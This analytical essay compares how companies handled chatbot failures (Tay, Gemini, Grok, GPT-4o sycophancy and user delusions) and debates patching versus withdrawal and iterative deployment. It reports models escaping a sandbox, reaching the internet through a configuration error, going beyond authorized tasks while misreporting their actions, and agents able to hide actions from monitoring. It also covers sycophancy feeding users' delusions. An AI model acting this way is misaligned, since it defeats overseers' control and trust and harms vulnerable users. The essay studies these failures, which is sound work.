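Microsoft designed Tay, a chatbot that learned from the people it talked to, for 18- to 24-year-olds on social media. Some of them coordinated to make it offensive. Microsoft switched it off within 24 hours to make "adjustments," according to BBC's *Tay*, and then kept it off Twitter indefinitely. Peter Lee, the company's head of research, said Tay would return only when Microsoft was confident that it could better anticipate malicious users.

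According to Fox Business' *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'*, Google's Gemini chatbot had been able to draw people for three weeks when historically inaccurate pictures went viral, and Google paused the feature that Thursday. The rest of Gemini stayed in service. Raghavan (2024), in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, blamed two faults. Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people but had not excluded requests where a range made no sense, and the model had also become too cautious.

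xAI's Grok, which replies to posts on the social network X, failed after an update late on July 7, 2025. By the next day it was praising Hitler. xAI disabled it after 16 hours and looked for the cause by removing parts of its instructions to see what changed. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) lists the lines that xAI identified, including one that told Grok to reply like a human and keep the post engaging. The company deleted the outdated instructions and put Grok back in service.

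According to xAI, the instructions had made Grok reinforce leanings users had shown in a thread. ChatGPT similarly kept confirming Allan Brooks's discovery. But Grok posted its replies in public, where anyone could take a screenshot, while Brooks's conversation stayed private for three weeks.

In 2026, OpenAI acted quickly several times on problems with models it had not released to customers. In July, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) described a model for long-running tasks that had failed in unexpected ways during limited internal use. The company paused access, built new tests and monitoring, and then restored limited access. In August, it paused some training after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, according to Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026).

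In September, a research model used a configuration error to reach the internet. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models for 11 days and resumed on October 1, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model had gone beyond its authorized tasks and had not always reported its actions accurately, according to Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*.

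### Which explanations fit the cases

The speed of the first response depended heavily on how visible the failure was. Tay, Gemini, Grok and the April 2025 update all failed in ways that people could recognize from a single screenshot. Delusions developed in private conversations, which OpenAI was not searching for signs of distress. But visibility does not explain what a company does once it knows about a harm. By September 2025, OpenAI knew a great deal about the harm, but it kept GPT-4o available to subscribers for five more months.

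Clear causes also made these failures easier to patch. xAI could point to the faulty lines, and OpenAI soon found that the April update had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. Nobody had to prove that the replies had injured anyone, because the replies themselves were the failure. When users developed delusions, many of the replies looked harmless one at a time, and experts disagreed about whether the chatbot had made the user ill. A company can still choose to act on a suspicion, as Character.AI did when it closed open-ended chat to minors without any finding that it had hurt them.

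Having an earlier version available affected how companies corrected a harm more than how quickly they did it. OpenAI could return to the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, while Microsoft had no better version of Tay and switched off the whole chatbot just as quickly. The March version was little help with delusions because it was sycophantic too. OpenAI had a safer model in GPT-4 Turbo, which later did better than GPT-4o in *DelusionEval*. But users would probably have lost many of GPT-4o's improvements if OpenAI had gone back that far, and the company had already refused to give up much smaller gains in April.

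Companies also preferred patches because they could find narrower fixes. OpenAI could send distressed messages to another model without changing everyone else's conversations. Each new measure then gave the company a reason to wait for results before trying something harsher. If each measure takes three months to build and three to evaluate, trying four in turn takes two years. Character.AI moved faster, but it still added a pop-up, a teen model, hourly notices and a report for parents before it closed the chat.

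User demand best explains why GPT-4o lasted so long. Tay was available for a day and Gemini's pictures of people for three weeks, so few people could have come to depend on them. GPT-4o had been gaining users for nearly 15 months when OpenAI first removed it, and OpenAI restored it within days because of protests. OpenAI removed it for good once far fewer people were using it. The two removals are a useful comparison because they involved the same company and model, although by February OpenAI also faced more lawsuits and had newer models with adjustable personalities.

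Demand is especially hard to satisfy when users like the trait that causes the harm. A study in *Nature* in April 2026 examined five models trained to sound warmer. They did worse on several tasks, including medical knowledge, and endorsed more false beliefs, according to Business Standard's *When AI chatbots become advisors, who is responsible when things go wrong?* (2026). If warmth and error tend to occur together, a company cannot easily restore the personality people miss without also restoring the errors.

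Keeping a popular model in service may also hurt people who have no part in the protests. Bowen Wan's parents allege that on February 9, four days before GPT-4o left ChatGPT, she reported a seizure and the chatbot encouraged her to keep lowering the dose of her epilepsy medication (IBTimes UK, *Woman, 31, Tragically Passes After ChatGPT Allegedly Assures Her*, 2026). OpenAI says newer models are better at recognizing urgent situations. If so, an earlier retirement might have helped her, but nobody can know what a newer model would have told her.

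Competition is a weaker explanation for the differences because it was present in nearly every case. Google and xAI were competing with OpenAI when they switched off their faulty features. Competition does help explain why OpenAI worried about losing users, as its "Code Orange" of October 2025 showed. But the company also paused training and shelved a model in 2026, when it still had rivals.

Lawsuits seem to have led companies to release patches sooner. On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards were weak in long conversations, and it launched parental controls five weeks later. The effect on withdrawal is less clear, since a company may fear that removing a model will look like an admission of fault. Liability also explains little about the fastest reversals, which came before a lawsuit could have had much influence.

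Six cases are too few to separate these explanations, particularly as several of them tend to occur together. For example, a fault that appears on the first day also appears before many users depend on the product. The contrast in the table is also probably sharper than the real one because of how the cases were selected. Tay is famous partly because it ended so quickly, and the delusions and deaths became known through lawsuits and the press. If a company noticed a slow harm early and quietly fixed it, the public might never hear of it. Companies could provide a fairer test by tracing every serious complaint in one year of their internal records to its outcome.

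### The case for patching

Patching may still have been the right choice. Withdrawing a chatbot takes it away from everyone, including people it helps, to protect a small group. Some of that group might then move to a service with weaker safeguards. A patch can protect the group while everyone else keeps the product, and a company can deliver the patch to hundreds of millions of people within days.

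Some independent evidence also suggests that patches worked. In October 2025, Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford compared GPT-5 with GPT-4o and found that GPT-5 was better at detecting mental health problems, as Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported. It gave advice suited to the user's condition instead of only a general referral to a hotline, but it still missed harmful patterns that developed over many exchanges. OpenAI said it had made its safeguards in long conversations more reliable.

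Drug regulators face a similar choice, and they too usually keep the product on sale. Downing and colleagues followed the 222 new drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration approved from 2001 through 2010. Over a median follow-up of 11.7 years, they counted 61 new boxed warnings (the most prominent kind on a US drug label), 59 safety communications and three withdrawals, according to Healio (2017). Nearly a third of the drugs had at least one of these safety events, but fewer than 2% were withdrawn for safety reasons.

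Other studies show a similar pattern. *How safe are new drugs?* reports that of 528 new drugs Canada approved between 1990 and 2009, 22 later left the market, 19 of them for safety reasons. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA’s Accelerated Approval* found that of 52 cancer drugs given accelerated approval, 36 later prompted some safety action but only two left the market over safety.

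A drug for a small group of patients can stay on sale even when it is very dangerous. The cancer drug ponatinib left the US market in 2013 because it could cause life-threatening blood clots. It returned two months later because its benefits outweighed that risk for the few patients who needed it, according to *Postmarketing safety of orphan drugs*. Defenders of GPT-4o could argue something similar for users who say it kept them alive, but they would need better evidence than testimonials.

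Chatbot companies look fast by the standards of drug safety. In the study by Downing and colleagues, the median time from a drug's approval to its first safety event was 4.2 years. OpenAI made its August 2025 changes about 15 months after GPT-4o became available.

The comparison is less favorable to chatbots when it includes the testing that drugs undergo before they go on sale. The FDA traditionally requires companies to show that a drug is safe and effective, generally in at least two well-controlled trials, according to *Analysis of Postapproval Clinical Trials of Therapeutics*. Many harmful or useless drugs fail at that stage, so the 222 approved drugs had already passed a demanding test. Their low withdrawal rate is weak evidence about products that never had to pass such a test. No regulator required OpenAI to test GPT-4o on people with a history of mania before releasing it.

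The FDA can also order further studies after approval and issue warnings itself, whereas OpenAI evaluated its own patches. Drug safety researchers can accumulate evidence about a pill because it normally stays the same from year to year, but each of OpenAI's frequent updates to GPT-4o could make earlier findings out of date.

Doctors add another check because they can ask a patient about side effects at the next visit. Sewell Setzer's therapist could not ask about the effects of Character.AI because he did not know Sewell used it.

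Drug trials are poor at finding harms that are slow or rare. Most of the main trials behind FDA approvals enroll fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less, according to The Hospitalist. But the FDA expects to miss some side effects and has the power to keep looking for them. Patching a chatbot is much easier to defend if someone other than its maker can check whether the patch worked and order a stronger measure if it did not.

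### The argument for releasing AI gradually

OpenAI also has a more general argument for correcting products while people use them. Under what it calls iterative deployment, it releases a system, learns from how people use it, and applies the lessons to the next one. Its long-term aim is artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do any intellectual task at least as well as a person. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, OpenAI argued that a gradual transition to AGI would let people work out what they want "while the stakes are relatively low."

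OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* concludes that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety." The company does not set out its reasoning as a list, but the conclusion depends on five claims:

1. AI improves in steps small enough that today's systems resemble the next ones.
2. Ordinary use exposes faults that tests miss.
3. Developers notice those faults while the damage is still limited.
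4. Developers then correct the faults, even when this costs them users or money.
5. The lessons still apply to later systems.

OpenAI says in a post that it initially withheld GPT-2, an early language model, because it expected a sudden jump to AGI. It now expects continuous progress. Fortune (2025) reported that Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, praised most of the post but accused the company of rewriting GPT-2's history. OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages in 2019, beginning with a smaller version, so it was being cautious and learning from use at the same time.

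The chatbot cases show that a small technical step can greatly change a model's behavior, though they cannot show whether progress will stay gradual. OpenAI expected the April 2025 update to be "fairly subtle", so it did not announce it in advance.

The claim that ordinary use exposes faults is much better supported. After the April rollback, OpenAI said people had begun using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice far more than a year earlier. Test designers could easily have missed a use that was still uncommon when they wrote their tests. The long-running model of July 2026 also failed in ways that OpenAI's existing tests had not captured.

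But companies could have found some of these faults before the public did. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that a researcher described the danger of "sycophant models" in 2021. In the fall of 2024, OpenAI and MIT surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and studied another 981 people for a month. On average, those who used the chatbot most had the worst mental and social outcomes. This may be because unhappy people used it more, but the result was still a good reason to examine heavy users' conversations before making the chatbot more agreeable.

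John Wentworth, who studies how to make AI systems do what people intend, disputes that developers will always notice faults in time. In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022), he accepts that trial and error works well in most technical fields, but argues that it fails when people cannot see a problem, do not know what to look for, or must wait too long for the result. His example of a slow failure is leaded gasoline, which made engines run more smoothly but damaged people's minds. A test would have had to run at large scale for decades to reveal the harm.

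Wentworth also argues that a correction can hide a fault. A manager who rewards programmers for reducing error messages may get software that fails without any message. Wentworth thinks training on human feedback has a similar effect, because it removes the faults that people notice and favors the ones they overlook.

Some evidence from chatbots supports him, such as the replies in Transluce's tests that combined a referral with a farewell note. But newer models did much better than GPT-4o in *DelusionEval*, so they improved outside OpenAI's own tests too. The delusions in the reported cases also developed over weeks or months, which is slow for a software test but short enough for a medical study to follow. Researchers could get results sooner by tracking early signs, such as a user sleeping less each week.

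OpenAI has varied in its willingness to correct faults when doing so hurts the company. In mid-October 2025, Altman wrote that the company had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and could make ChatGPT friendlier again. OpenAI didn't publish its measurements of the October update until about two weeks later, and psychologists were still finding dangerous replies in November. However, the company shelved GPT-6.1 Astra shortly before its planned release. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar." Shelving it must have disappointed some customers, but none had come to depend on the model.

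The evidence that lessons carry over from one model to the next is also mixed. In 2023, Microsoft added OpenAI's technology to its Bing search engine. In long conversations, the chatbot made threats and told a New York Times columnist that it loved him. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that this led to a discussion inside OpenAI about how such models might manipulate people. Yet two and a half years later, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards weakened in long conversations. The company cautions that insights from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for future ones.

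The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned that AI could cause human extinction, rejects this approach for the most powerful systems. In *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"*, MIRI argues that if superintelligence has a decent chance of killing everyone, developers should wait until they know how to build it safely, because people can learn only from mistakes that someone survives. MIRI also disputes that companies like OpenAI are the only source of meaningful evidence about AI safety.

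OpenAI says that some future models may be too risky despite their benefits, and that it might then limit them to trusted users or controlled settings, or release only tools that the models had developed. Its supporters can add that people learn things from real systems that they don't learn from theory, and that less careful rivals might not wait. The two sides disagree most about whether a dangerous system would first fail in small, noticeable and fixable ways.

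*Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?* (2025) asks whether developers could reach safety by starting with a fairly powerful AI that is more or less under control and carefully making it more corrigible, until it reliably lets people correct it or shut it down. The essay takes this possibility seriously but still argues that trying to build a corrigible superintelligence would be reckless and would probably fail.

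### How far the chatbot cases apply to more capable systems

Dependence should have the same effect with more capable systems, because a slow harm appears only after users have had time to build their work or lives around the product. The evidence against GPT-4o, for example, accumulated during the same months that people became attached to it.

Suppose a state uses an AI system to assess disability claims. The system is faster than the staff it replaced and makes fewer mistakes overall, but it often rejects people with one uncommon illness. Each rejection looks reasonable on its own, so nobody notices the pattern for three years. By then, the experienced assessors have left and other offices have connected their software to the system. Officials would probably patch it even if they had serious doubts, because switching it off would delay payments to everyone.

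Patching might have been the right decision at that point, but only because the state had no good alternative left. It could have kept some assessors and asked them to decide a random sample of claims without seeing the system's answers. That would have preserved a way to replace the system and exposed the fault sooner.

Trust can also delay detection. Brooks relied on ChatGPT to check its own claims, and an organization would make a similar mistake if it asked an AI system to audit the system's own decisions. A second system might not help much if it had been trained on the same data and missed the same errors.

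Other features of the chatbot cases may not apply to more capable systems. Brooks and the other users had separate crises in private, which made the pattern hard to see. A system that controlled a power grid could fail everywhere at once, and people would notice immediately, but perhaps too late to prevent serious damage.

GPT-4o did nothing to stop OpenAI from changing or retiring it, but more capable agents may be harder to monitor. In October 2026, METR and Redwood Research, two organizations that evaluate AI safety, reported weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system. One would have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI said it had patched all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes. If a system can conceal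 what it does, its developer loses the feedback that gradual release depends on.

OpenAI's training pauses are encouraging because the company stopped important work soon after finding a failure. But the paused models had no customers, and the breaches were relatively easy to define, such as an agent reaching the internet from a closed environment. A trusted AI adviser whose recommendations get slightly worse each month may never cause such an obvious breach. The harder test will be withdrawing a capable model that many customers rely on while experts still disagree about whether it has done any harm.
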